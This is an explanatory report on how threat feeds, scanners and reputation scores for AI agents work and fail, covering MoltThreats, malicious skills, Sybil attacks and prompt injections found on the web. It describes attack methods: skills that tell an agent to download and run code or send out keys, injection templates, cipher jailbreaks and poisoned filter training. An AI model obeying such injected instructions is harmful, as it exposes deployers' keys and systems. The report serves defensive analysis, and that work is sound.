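# Crowdsourced threat intelligence and reputation systems for AI agents: what they can and cannot tell a deployer

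## What reports and reputation scores are, and what a deployer needs from them

In crowdsourced threat intelligence, many separate people and organisations pool information about attacks so that each can guard against those the others have already met. In a reputation system, participants report how a seller, a product or another participant behaved, and an operator publishes a summary. Online auction sites were running such systems in the 1990s. AI agents began using both more recently. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as running code, calling online services or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Its deployer is the person or organisation that runs the agent and bears the consequences of its actions.

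A deployer needs shared information when, for example, an agent is about to act on text from a web page, an employee wants to give the agent an add-on from a public marketplace, or the agent has found another agent that offers to do part of a job for advance payment. In each case the choice is to go ahead, stop or ask a person, and the deployer often has no first-hand knowledge of whoever wrote the page, published the add-on or owns the other agent.

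The danger in the fetched page is prompt injection, which is text placed in content an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it follow someone else's instructions. Add-ons can also carry prompt injections, along with harmful code. Most add-ons are skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions, often with code, that give an agent a new ability. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test collection of malicious skills, describes one called google-workspace whose instruction file told the agent to download a program from an outside address and run it as a "prerequisite". An agent takes that for ordinary set-up guidance and complies. Of the 703 malicious skills the researchers gathered from public sources, 607 used the fake-prerequisite trick. There are now too many skills to check them all by hand. One marketplace, ClawHub, lists over 64,000, and another,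 SkillsMP, lists over 1.6 million.

### Reports, verdicts and scores

A report is someone's statement that they observed something. A report on google-workspace might say that on a certain date the reporter's agent loaded a certain version of the skill, and that the skill contained an instruction to fetch an archive from a certain address and run the contents. A verdict is the judgement a scanner or human reviewer then makes, such as "malicious" or "benign". A reputation score is a number that summarises what others have reported about an agent, skill or provider, such as 4.7 stars or 98% satisfactory.

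Turning a report into a verdict means dropping the circumstances and applying a threshold. The security company ESET (2026) describes how it does this in its threat report for the first half of the year. It sets aside the skills that look benign, then tags the files in the rest by what they do. Of the remaining skills, 84% execute commands, 31% download third-party tools and 6% load credentials. ESET acknowledges that harmless skills do these things too, so much depends on which of them a skill combines. One skill that ESET blocked as malicious offered video evaluation through Google's Gemini service and loaded the user's access key from a configuration file. ESET objected that the author could later change the instructions and send the key to themselves. ESET describes no theft, and the risk may be a good reason to block the skill, but a deployer who sees only the word "malicious" will suppose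 that it steals keys.

People also disagree about which skills are malicious. ESET classed a group of red-team skills, which automate the kinds of attacks authorised security testers carry out, as malicious. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) puts such tools in a separate category, on the grounds that whether to call them malicious depends on context.

A score loses more information, including who made the reports, how serious each one was and whether the reporters were independent. An agent with 98 good jobs and two thefts gets the same 98% as an agent with 98 good jobs and two late deliveries. The rule for combining reports can also distort the result on its own. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, took scanner results for 62,219 skills on the marketplace Skills.sh and found that at least one scanner had flagged 19% of them.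 They then counted a repository, a project folder that often holds many skills, as flagged if any skill in it was. The rate rose to 46%, and to 61% among repositories with more than 1,000 installs. The skills were the same, but a repository with more skills has more chances to be flagged.

Much of this information reaches a deployer through a threat feed, a regularly updated list of reported threats that a subscriber's systems can read and act on. Each checkable item in the feed is called an indicator, such as a web domain, a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) or the text of a prompt. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a guidance document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, warns that an indicator is not much use without context. A defender who knows which attack an indicator belongs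 to, when it was last seen in use and how long it is likely to stay useful can decide whether to log it, monitor it or block it. The document also describes a trade-off between precision and durability. A hash identifies one file exactly but stops matching after a trivial edit, while a description of the attacker's methods is less exact but stays useful for longer. The verbatim text of a malicious prompt is close to a hash, since an attacker can reword it with almost no effort.

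Ideally every entry would also carry its provenance, meaning evidence of who made the report, what they observed and whether anyone has altered the record since. A digital signature provides part of this by showing that the holder of a particular key signed this exact text, but the text may still be false, and the same person may hold many other keys.

### One reporter or fifty

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants to sway a count, a vote or an average. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which concerns peer-to-peer networks. These networks spread copies of data or work across strangers' machines, and the redundancy is worthless if one party is posing as all the strangers.

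Douceur asks how a participant could learn that two remote identities belong to different parties. A trusted agency could certify it. Without one, the participant can test each identity by setting it a task that uses resources, such as a computational puzzle. But a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members, and if the tests don't all run at the same time, it can reuse one machine to pass as any number. The remaining option is to accept newcomers when enough existing members vouch for them, but an attacker who gets that many false identities accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no large system meets.

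Reputation scores are therefore easy to raise with false praise and just as easy to lower with false complaints. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, describes a case in which one agent registers several identities and uses three of them to report good dealings with a fourth. A deployer's agent then looks up the fourth and finds an unfamiliar agent with good reviews. Some people already appear to run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only around 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Running many agents is not dishonest in itself, but it means that the number of agents on such a platform doesn't show how many independent sources there are. Measured cases of rating abuse are covered later, in the discussion of ERC-8004, a system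 of agent ratings on a public blockchain.

An attacker can also use identities one after another. Friedman and Resnick (2001) observe in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that if new names are free, anyone can drop a bad record by taking one. Everyone else then has reason to distrust newcomers, because any of them may be a past offender under a new name.

Friedman and Resnick use a simple game to measure the harm done when players can freely change names. Each round pairs players at random, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1; if both cheat, each gets 0; if only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. After every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. With permanent names, nearly everyone cooperates, since a player who cheats can expect bad treatment in the next round. With free names, a player can cheat and return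 as a newcomer with no record. Cooperation can be restored by a convention that newcomers "pay their dues", under which established players cheat them often enough that a player would lose more by starting over than they gain by cheating. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. The average payoff per round is then at most 1 − α/(2 − α) instead of 1, or about 0.95 if a tenth of the players are replaced each round. This seemingly small loss comes from mistreating newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

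So an agent with no history deserves little credit for having no complaints. Charging for identities helps somewhat, though a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat shuts out poor honest users. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that issues each person one unreplaceable pseudonym per community, using cryptography so that even the intermediary cannot link the pseudonym to the person. This relies on a central authority, which Douceur found indispensable. Nobody has yet built one for agents at scale. Reid and colleagues say a trustworthy reputation system must resist Sybil attacks and correct for language models' tendency to overweight praise when they summarise what agents say of one another. In August 2026 they knew of no deployed system that did either.

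### How often a flag is right

Suppose that every report is honest and arrives intact. A flag can still be wrong most of the time, and the reason is arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, the share of all items that really are harmful before anyone applies a test. Let q be the detection rate, the share of harmful items that the scanner flags, and f the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. Out of N skills, pN are malicious and the scanner flags pqN of those. The other (1 − p)N are harmless and it flags (1 − p)fN of them. Precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

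precision = pq / (pq + (1 − p)f)

Between March and May 2026, ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and flagged over 3,000 as directly malicious, or roughly 1 in 300. This is only a rough guide to the base rate, because it includes any false positives and leaves out any malicious skills ESET missed. A heading in Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) presents it as the share of skills that are malicious.

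Suppose a marketplace has 30,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, and a scanner has illustrative rates of q = 90% and f = 5%. The scanner flags 90 of the malicious skills. It also flags 5% of the 29,900 harmless ones, which is 1,495. Of its 1,585 flags, 90 are right, so its precision is 5.7%.

Better detection would barely improve precision. A scanner that caught all 100 would reach 6.3%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would bring precision to 38%. Axelsson derived the same result for alarms on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showing that the false-alarm rate limits the system when attacks are rare. He added that most human operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

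A 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate look generous to real scanners. Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, and none achieved both. The table applies four of their measured results to the same marketplace of 30,000.

| Scanner | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
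| Illustrative scanner | 90% | 5% | 90 | 1,495 | 5.7% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 98.4% | 23.4% | 98 | 7,004 | 1.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 87 | 4,635 | 1.8% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 29 | 613 | 4.5% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 22 | 30 | 42% |

VirusTotal, a service that runs a file past many antivirus engines, has the highest precision but misses almost four in five malicious skills. Its false-positive rate is based on only four errors. Detection rates also depend on the attacks as well as the scanner. On the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues found in the wild, VirusTotal's rate was 66 percentage points higher than on the whole benchmark. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, so a scanner that recognises one big campaign can score well on them and still miss a different campaign.

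More recent tests have not closed the gap. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (November 2026) reports that Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. If 1 in 300 skills were malicious, about 1 in 180 of the scanner's flags would be correct. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its detector flagged only 620 of 150,108 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of them, a precision of 65%. The detector reached that precision by raising very few false alarms, but nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed.

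The base rate is also uncertain. At the start of the period, ESET's scans showed about 600 blocked skills among 60,000, or 1 in 100, which would give the illustrative scanner a precision of 15%. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 1 in 630, which would give it a precision of 2.8%. A deployer who reads "90% accurate" on a vendor's page can't tell which precision applies without knowing the base rate.

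A second opinion is very useful if it is independent. If two illustrative scanners made their errors independently, both would flag 81 of the malicious skills and about 75 of the harmless ones, so precision among the skills they both flagged would rise to 52%. Fifty accounts controlled by one person don't provide independent opinions. Scanners often disagree, as ClawHub's warning labels will show, but they can also make the same mistakes. Holzbauer and colleagues re-examined 2,887 pairings of a skill with its repository that two scanners had both flagged, this time considering the surrounding project, and only 15 still looked suspicious. Their check was largely automated, and a careful attacker could make a whole project look legitimate enough to pass it, but such a large drop suggests the two scanners were often making the same mistake.

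A flag with 5.7% precision is still useful for deciding which skills to review. Flagged skills are 17 times as likely to be malicious as the average skill, and reviewers would find one malicious skill for about every 18 they check. The detector in *SkillScreen* (2026) is used this way, with high-scoring skills sent to human review. An unflagged skill in the example has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of being malicious, which is reassuring unless the attacker ran the same scanner before publishing. But the flag is very poor grounds for blocking a skill everywhere or publicly naming its author, because 1,495 of the flagged skills are harmless.

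A deployer therefore needs answers to four questions about every feed, label and score in the eight cases that follow. What did anyone observe rather than infer? Who observed it, and how would the deployer know that ten reporters are ten separate parties? How much money, effort or slowly built reputation would someone have to give up to lie? Who can correct a wrong report, and does the correction reach the systems that have already acted on the report?

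## MoltThreats: agents reporting malicious prompts to one another

MoltThreats is a threat feed that AI agents write and read. An agent that finds a malicious prompt, skill or web address files a report, and human maintainers decide whether to publish it. Subscribing agents download the published entries every two days as rules about what to block. The feed belongs to PromptIntel, a database of malicious prompts that the security researcher Thomas Roccia (2025) launched in October 2025 as a community project. MoltThreats appeared on the skill marketplace ClawHub in February 2026.

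There seem to be no public figures for how many prompts the database holds, or how many agents report to it or use its feed. The closest evidence is ClawHub's record for PromptIntel's *MoltThreats*, which showed 3,085 downloads, three stars and eight installs in mid-2026. Agents can call the service without installing the skill from ClawHub, so the install count is not a count of users, and the downloads may include repeat visits and automated copying. Still, nothing public suggests that the service is large, and size matters a good deal because the feed relies on several agents seeing the same thing.

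### From a report to a rule

The instructions in PromptIntel's *MoltThreats* include a worked example about a server named get-weather-data. The server offers weather lookups over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It also reads the agent's environment variables, where deployers often keep access keys, and sends the keys to an address on webhook.site.

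An agent that notices this fills in eight required fields: a title of 5 to 100 characters, one of eleven categories, a severity from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, a description, a list of indicators such as domains, a fingerprint, and a recommendation. The recommendation is the rule other agents should apply. PromptIntel lists it as required but also calls it the most important optional field. The agent can add a sample of the offending code or text. Its user has to approve the report before it goes out.

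The confidence figure is the reporting agent's own estimate. PromptIntel suggests 0.9 or more for something the agent observed directly and 0.5 to 0.7 for something suspicious but unclear. An agent that is usually right and one that is right half the time can both write 0.95, the figure in the example report, and PromptIntel doesn't describe any correction for this difference.

Each access key allows 5 reports an hour and 20 a day. These limits contain a malfunctioning agent but do less against a patient attacker, who can register five agents an hour from a single internet address. A person has to create each key on the website, but PromptIntel mentions no check that five accounts belong to five people.

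To avoid duplicates, the reporting agent next downloads the current feed for that category and drops its report if it adds nothing new. The service then removes duplicates by fingerprint. This is hard to make sense of, because PromptIntel describes a fingerprint as representing a pattern of behaviour but requires it to be a version 4 UUID, a long identifier generated at random. Two agents that encounter get-weather-data separately will generate different fingerprints, so comparing fingerprints can't show that their reports concern the same server. A file hash doesn't have this problem, because everyone who computes it from the same file gets the same result.

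PromptIntel also requires several agents to have observed the same behaviour, though it does not specify how many, so their reports have to be matched. If fingerprints can't link the reports, someone presumably has to do it from the server names, domains and descriptions. The first duplicate check also discourages corroboration, because agents that meet an attack already in the feed should not report it. As a result, nobody gets new evidence that the attack is still going on or that the first reporters were right.

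Agents in a small network will rarely corroborate one another's reports. If each agent has a 1% chance of encountering a particular malicious skill before it disappears, the chance that at least two encounter it is about 0.3% among eight agents, 26% among 100, and over 99.9% among 1,000.

PromptIntel then weighs the stated confidence and how the reports are spread over time, and human maintainers review what is left. Agents receive only approved entries, which go into the feed with an action, an expiry date and a flag that the maintainers can set to revoke them. Subscribers sync every 48 hours, so a new entry can take up to two days to reach an agent. Revocations are subject to the same delay, so a harmless skill can stay blocked for up to two days after the maintainers clear it.

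### Three agents that agree

A deployer can give more weight to three agents' reports of the same skill if the agents' errors are independent. Suppose each agent wrongly reports 5% of the harmless skills it examines. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three report a given harmless skill is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If all three run the same model and share its errors, the chance is close to 5%, about 400 times higher.

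The table applies this to the marketplace from the previous section, which has 30,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. It assumes that each agent catches 90% of the malicious skills. In the middle row, the agents always reach the same verdict on a tenth of the skills and judge the rest independently.

| Relation between the three agents | Malicious skills all three report | Harmless skills all three report | Precision |
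|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 73 | 4 | 95% |
| Shared judgement on a tenth of skills | 75 | 153 | 33% |
| Same model, all errors shared | 90 | 1,495 | 5.7% |

In the last row, the second and third reports add nothing, and precision is the same as for one agent alone. The middle row is perhaps more worrying, since even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Agents built on the same model, with similar instructions, could easily overlap more than that, even if they are honest and have different owners. Holzbauer and colleagues' two scanners were separate products, yet they often seemed to make the same mistakes.

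A MoltThreats report has no field for the model that produced it, so a maintainer with three reports, each with a confidence of 0.95, can't easily tell which row of the table applies. Asking reporters to name their model would help if they answered honestly.

The maintainers' judgement is the most likely source of an independent check. Its value depends on whether they examine the server themselves or only read the reports for plausibility, and PromptIntel gives no details beyond "review and verify". They could also have little time for each report, since fifty agents reporting at the daily limit would send 1,000 reports a day.

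PromptIntel runs a public leaderboard of reporters, sorted by reputation and approval rate. An agent builds reputation by submitting accurate reports that maintainers approve for the feed. Ranking by approval rate discourages junk, which ranking by number of reports would encourage. But a reporter protecting its rate will also submit obvious cases and hold back the odd, half-understood ones, where a second reviewer would be most useful. Reporters can gain reputation by being the first to report a threat, but not by confirming a published report, because the duplicate check forbids submitting it again. PromptIntel mentions no loss of reputation when an approved entry later proves wrong.

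The most obvious motive for submitting a false report is commercial. A developer of a weather skill, for example, would gain if agents refused to install a rival's. The developer would need a few accounts, a plausible story and a maintainer who didn't check the report closely. The developer could also submit true reports first to build a good record, though this would take time. PromptIntel doesn't state whether maintainers review reports from high-reputation accounts less strictly, but overworked reviewers often do.

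### What the rule does in the deployer's agent

After each sync, the agent copies entries into a local file named SHIELD.md. The format comes from nova-hunting's *shield.md*, a specification for a security policy that the agent loads into its context (the text its model works from). Before the agent installs or runs a skill, calls a tool, connects to an MCP server, makes a network request or reads a secret, it has to compare the action with the listed threats and record a decision. It can block the action, ask the user a yes-or-no question, or log the event and continue. If several entries match, the strictest one applies.

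In the rule language, a condition can compare a skill's name, the address of an outgoing request, or the path of a file or secret, and conditions can be joined only with OR. But the example report on get-weather-data recommends blocking when the skill name contains "get-weather" AND there is a request to webhook.site. An agent that ignores the second condition will block every skill with "get-weather" in its name, such as a harmless get-weather-forecast by another author. An agent that treats AND as OR will also block every request to webhook.site, which developers use for ordinary testing. A language model may well interpret AND as the reporter meant it, but two agents may not interpret it the same way. Only one of PromptIntel's four other sample rules fits the rule language.

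Even a valid name rule, such as "skill name contains get-weather", blocks the innocent get-weather-forecast and lets the original attacker through under the name weather-now. Requiring an exact match would avoid blocking most innocent skills but make the rule even easier to evade by renaming. Matching the domain is probably better, at least if the attacker owns it. In this example the attacker uses a public service, so a domain rule also blocks the service's other users.

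Although the feed covers malicious prompts, the language has no condition for prompt text. If an entry's rule doesn't match, the agent may fall back on exact strings in the entry's title or description. A long malicious prompt fits poorly in either field, because the title holds at most 100 characters and agents should leave long descriptions out of SHIELD.md unless matching requires them.

If an entry's confidence is 0.85 or above, the agent applies the listed action. Below 0.85, it asks the user first, unless the entry is a block with critical severity, which it applies anyway. A reporter who is only 40% sure can therefore propose an entry that stops agents outright by rating the threat critical, if the maintainers leave both values unchanged. The exception has some justification because some threats are too serious to wait for certainty. But asking the user also halts the action until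 the user answers, so the exception mainly removes the user's chance to overrule a doubtful entry. This protects users who approve every request, at the expense of those who would have checked the entry.

The same threshold has the odd effect of making mild entries more disruptive when the reporter was less sure of them. An agent that matches a "log" entry with confidence 0.9 carries on, but if the entry's confidence is 0.6, the agent has to stop and ask.

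An agent should load at most 25 threats at once, preferring block entries rated high or critical in severity, and it can't match anything against threats it hasn't loaded. The list is limited because it takes up space in the model's context, whereas a conventional blocklist sits in a separate program and can hold millions of entries. ESET flagged over 3,000 skills as malicious in three months, and 25 exact names would cover less than 1% of them, though one good domain rule might cover a whole campaign.

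When nothing matches, the action is "log", and the agent proceeds. Any other default would make the agent unusable, since almost everything it does is absent from the feed. But this default means that a new attack, an old attack with a new name and the 26th threat on the list are all treated like a harmless request. A deployer who sees "no match" in the log learns only that the action didn't resemble any of 25 entries. The log is also weak evidence because the model writes it, and nova-hunting warns that such records are not authoritative audits.

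The specification also lists more basic limits. The model can ignore the policy, a prompt injection can try to override it, and compliance varies from run to run. The agent can't see what happens inside its tools or where a redirected request ends up. nova-hunting recommends SHIELD.md as an early guardrail against accidents, "not as a security boundary". This seems right, and it leaves the feed weakest against prompt injection, the attack that most concerns a deployer, because a successful injection can stop the model from consulting SHIELD.md. nova-hunting plans a later version in which software outside the model enforces the same rules.

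### Threat reports as text an agent reads

Until then, each entry also reaches the model as text. PromptIntel describes the recommendation field as the instruction that other agents will execute to protect themselves. Once the user has first consented to blocking, new entries can take effect without further approval. Setting up MoltThreats also involves adding instructions to the agent's core configuration files to check everything against SHIELD.md. An outsider who got hostile wording past the maintainers would therefore reach many agents through a channel they had been instructed to follow.

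VirusTotal's audit on ClawHub's *MoltThreats* (2026) page passed the skill in May, though another ClawHub scan had earlier labelled it suspicious. The audit describes the skill's long instructions to agents as "a potential prompt injection surface" but finds that they all serve the stated security purpose. Because the audit assesses the instructions PromptIntel wrote, it can't cover entries that arrive later.

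Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, faced the same problem with an article on prompt injection. The article opens with a notice asking AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow its sample commands. The notice works only on agents that obey instructions they find on web pages, which is also what makes them vulnerable to prompt injection.

SHIELD.md limits the damage somewhat. It keeps entries short, and none of its three actions gives an agent new permissions. APPROVE in a rule means "ask for approval". So if the model sticks to the format, a false entry can stop or interrupt an agent but can't make it send money or reveal a key. The model is again the weak point, because it may not stick to the format when a title or rule contains text that reads like an order.

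False entries that only block something harmless are the more likely harm. Maintainers can revoke them, and they eventually expire. Users can also withdraw consent, after which the agent asks them instead of blocking automatically. The author of the harmless get-weather-forecast skill is worse off. PromptIntel describes no way for authors of blocked skills to be notified or to appeal, so an author whose installs fall may never find out why.

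### Exact text and Nova rules

A report of a malicious prompt is most useful if it also helps catch prompts nobody has reported yet. The two kinds of indicator in PromptIntel's main database differ greatly in how well they do this.

Filigran, the company behind the threat-intelligence platform OpenCTI, lists a connector that imports PromptIntel's prompts. For each one, the connector creates an indicator that matches prompts with identical text. If the record includes a Nova rule, the connector imports that as a second indicator. Nova is Roccia's format for rules that recognise malicious prompts by their features instead of their whole text.

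Rewording a prompt defeats exact-text matching, as the security firm dogesec points out. Prompts are even easier to disguise than files, because an altered program may stop working, whereas a language model will usually understand a reworded sentence. But exact matching rarely flags harmless prompts, since few innocent people will type the same 60 words.

A Nova rule can search a prompt for keywords or text patterns, measure how close its meaning is to a reference sentence, and ask a language model a question about it. A final condition states which combination of results counts as a match. dogesec says these rules detect behaviour, whereas the exact-text indicator detects strings, and expects the rules to keep working when attackers reword their prompts.

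How well these tests work depends on the rule's condition. dogesec reproduces a PromptIntel record of a prompt asking for a program that accepts commands over a network connection and runs them. The record's Nova rule includes two meaning tests and a question for a language model, and only one of the three has to match. But the prompt must also contain the word "socket" and one word from each of two further groups. If someone asks for the same program without using "socket", or asks in French, the rule won't match, however close the meaning is. The keywords may be there to limit cost and false alarms, but they bring back some of the sensitivity to wording that the other tests are meant to remove.

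The rule can also flag harmless requests. Computing students and system administrators write programs that run commands over a network, and they could ask for one in similar words. dogesec itself notes that the same prompt can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. A rule that matches the request doesn't account for who is asking or what the agent has permission to do. Where the rule relies on a language model's output, two deployers running it on the same model will also get the same errors.

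Ratings from other users might help a subscriber choose among rules, and Filigran's connector combines them with severity to compute a score. The record that dogesec shows had 95 views but no ratings, so its average score was 0, and dogesec's conversion copies that number into a confidence field. A subscriber could easily mistake a confidence of 0 for a poor rating, when nobody had rated the indicator. The prompt's severity is also listed as medium in the record but is high in the rule inside it.

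SHIELD.md contains none of this, because its language has no way to include a Nova rule. A deployer who wants that kind of matching has to run Nova separately.

### How often attackers reuse their text

Exact or nearly exact matching would still be useful if attackers mostly copied one another. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion web pages a month. Google first searched for familiar phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place on its page, and then had people check the results. In early trials most phrase matches were harmless, often because the page was a research paper or a blog post about prompt injection.

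The injections that remained after the checks included pranks, harmless instructions to add relevant context to AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away. Google also found a small number that tried to steal data or delete files. Most of these were crude, and some appeared to be experiments. Detections in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the rise is hard to interpret because Google gives no absolute count.

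Google did not report on reuse, but the security company Forcepoint did. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published the same week, Forcepoint's Sewani described injections on ten live sites. Several domains shared templates, which Sewani took as a sign of organised tooling. Ten sites is a small sample for that conclusion, and people copying an example from a blog post would also produce shared templates. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

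Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report a much larger count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They checked the 31,206 matches by labelling similar cases in groups and inspecting unclear ones by hand, and confirmed 15,387 as real injections. Grouping texts that shared most of their words produced 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts (roughly, websites or servers) and another on 373.

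This reuse seems to favor sharing, since a report from one site would have helped at a thousand others. But eight of the ten most common templates appeared on 15 hosts or fewer, and four of them on a single host, so much of the repetition is one site using the same text on many pages. Two hosts can also have the same owner. The templates also have blanks, so an indicator has to tolerate small changes to benefit from the reuse. The template on 373 hosts, for example, asks the model for a varying quantity of random output, and an exact-text feed would need a new entry for each number.

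A feed that ranked injections by number of sightings would also mostly show nuisances, because the injections that matter most to a deployer are rare. Over 4,000 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from AI systems, and about 3,100 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was an AI. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. When Khodayari and colleagues tested injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text.

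In the Common Crawl data, only 43% of phrase matches were injections. By host, the share was lower still, with confirmed injections on 285 of the 999 hosts that contained a suspicious phrase. An agent that blocked every host with a matching phrase would have blocked 714 hosts with no confirmed injection, many of them presumably sites that teach people about the attack.

### Learning a filter from a few examples

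A third way to use a report is to train a filter on it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse. Although jailbreaks come from the user and prompt injections come from content the agent reads, in both cases a defender has to work out what they can learn from one example.

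The researchers gave the defences a few successful examples, sometimes only one, of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to different harmful requests. The researchers used the examples and imitations to adapt five kinds of defence. One generated text patterns, another retrained the language model that screened incoming prompts, and the others used similarity scores, examples placed in the screening model's context, or a protective addition to the user's prompt. The researchers tested each defence on new attacks that used the same strategies and on attacks that used altered versions of them. For example, one strategy hid requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, and its altered version used Morse code.

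Retraining the screening model worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%, averaged over three target models. The text patterns reduced the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but lost far more of their effect on altered ones than retraining did. Every method increased refusals of ordinary requests, retraining the least. Peng and colleagues found that writing more imitations per example made retraining much more effective, while using a more capable model to write them made only a modest difference.

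These results date from 2024, on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the researchers designed the altered attacks themselves as relatives of the originals, so the results don't show how well defences handle new strategies. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an existing filter, LlamaGuard-8B, on three types of jailbreak without retraining it for them, and the filter caught 50%, 20% and 12% of them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled data, and the detector's quality fell over the next nine months. Retraining it regularly on its own labels kept it up to date because the attacks changed slowly. If they had changed abruptly, the detector might have been retrained on its own mistakes.

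In more recent systems, this kind of updating is routine. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in commercial use that is retrained when someone confirms a new threat, and follows the filter through six rounds of training. *GuardrailAgent* (November 2026) collects new public jailbreak datasets weekly or monthly and uses signs of popularity as a rough guide to their quality.

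A filter that learns so much from one true example can also learn from a false one. *Rapid Poison*, a 2026 reply to Peng and colleagues, reports that Anthropic uses the method in its production safeguards and that planted samples can make such a filter flag harmless text. A false entry in SHIELD.md blocks one name or address, and a maintainer can find and revoke it, but undoing a false training example may mean retraining the filter without it. Checking reports before they are used is therefore more important for a filter than for a list, and choosing datasets by popularity does not verify the reports in them.

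## The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition: a volunteer feed that was measured

Nobody seems to have published figures on how well MoltThreats' reporting and review work, but figures exist for an older volunteer feed that listed web domains instead of prompts. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition formed in 2020 to collect reports of pandemic-themed scams and attacks, and shared the resulting blocklist for free. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the coalition openly as researchers, downloaded its list as often as every five minutes, and checked when other defenders had acted against the same domains.

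### Many members, few contributors

Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos founded the coalition on March 19, 2020, as a Slack workspace. It had 1,500 members after a week and over 4,000 after three months. Members said they worked for security vendors, hospitals, banks, police forces and other organizations, but the coalition didn't check this. It verified the identities only of the hundred or so volunteers it admitted to private channels, using their social media profiles.

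At first, members posted suspicious domains all over Slack. A volunteer compared that week to the Wild West in an account published by DomainTools, a company that tracks web domains. The coalition then moved its reports to a group on AlienVault OTX, a free exchange for threat data. Of the 738 people it accepted into the group, 47 contributed, and ten made 90% of the contributions. The two busiest posted on a fixed schedule and said they drew on newly registered domains and public logs of website certificates. They were therefore probably filtering bulk data rather than reporting attacks they had seen themselves.

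In Sophos AI's *lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020), Saxe reports that "hundreds of volunteers" submitted indicators. Anyone who judged the feed by its membership would have overestimated how many sources it had even more. Slack activity peaked within two weeks, and by July members were posting fewer than ten messages a day in the public channels.

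### Ten scanners had to agree

Volunteers initially checked the reports by hand. In April the coalition switched to an automated check against the 84 domain scanners on VirusTotal. If ten or more flagged a domain, it went on the blocklist. If fewer than four did, the coalition dropped it, and volunteers were supposed to review the cases in between. (A spokesman gave KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a security news site, a slightly different range for manual review, five to nine.)

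Only 23 of the 84 scanners flagged more than 5% of the listed domains, so the ten-flag threshold in practice required flags from nearly half of the scanners that contributed much. Of the domains that volunteers submitted through AlienVault, 5.14% passed, and they made up 1.23% of the list. Nearly all the other listed domains came from security companies. Some of those companies also had trouble meeting the threshold, and the coalition lowered it for sources it trusted, such as the anti-phishing company Cofense.

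The new check also made the list much less specific to the pandemic. Before the switch, the list was much shorter, and up to 73% of its domains had pandemic-related words in their names. Afterwards, between 1.4% and 3.6% did. Over the whole period, more domains contained "whatsapp" than contained any of the researchers' 370 pandemic keywords. The domains that passed the new check were ordinary phishing because the scanners were good at recognising it.

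Bouwman and colleagues searched internet traffic records to see what the threshold kept out, and found about three million domains with pandemic keywords. At least one scanner flagged 188,305 of them, but 162,406 of those were flagged only by Fortinet's scanner. Another 5,767 had between four and ten flags. Only 610 met the coalition's standard, and 535 of those were on its list. Nobody knows how many of the 5,767 were malicious, so the number of real threats the coalition missed is uncertain. But a volunteer who was the first to spot a threat had almost no chance of getting it published until enough scanners had flagged it too.

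### Scanners that copy one another

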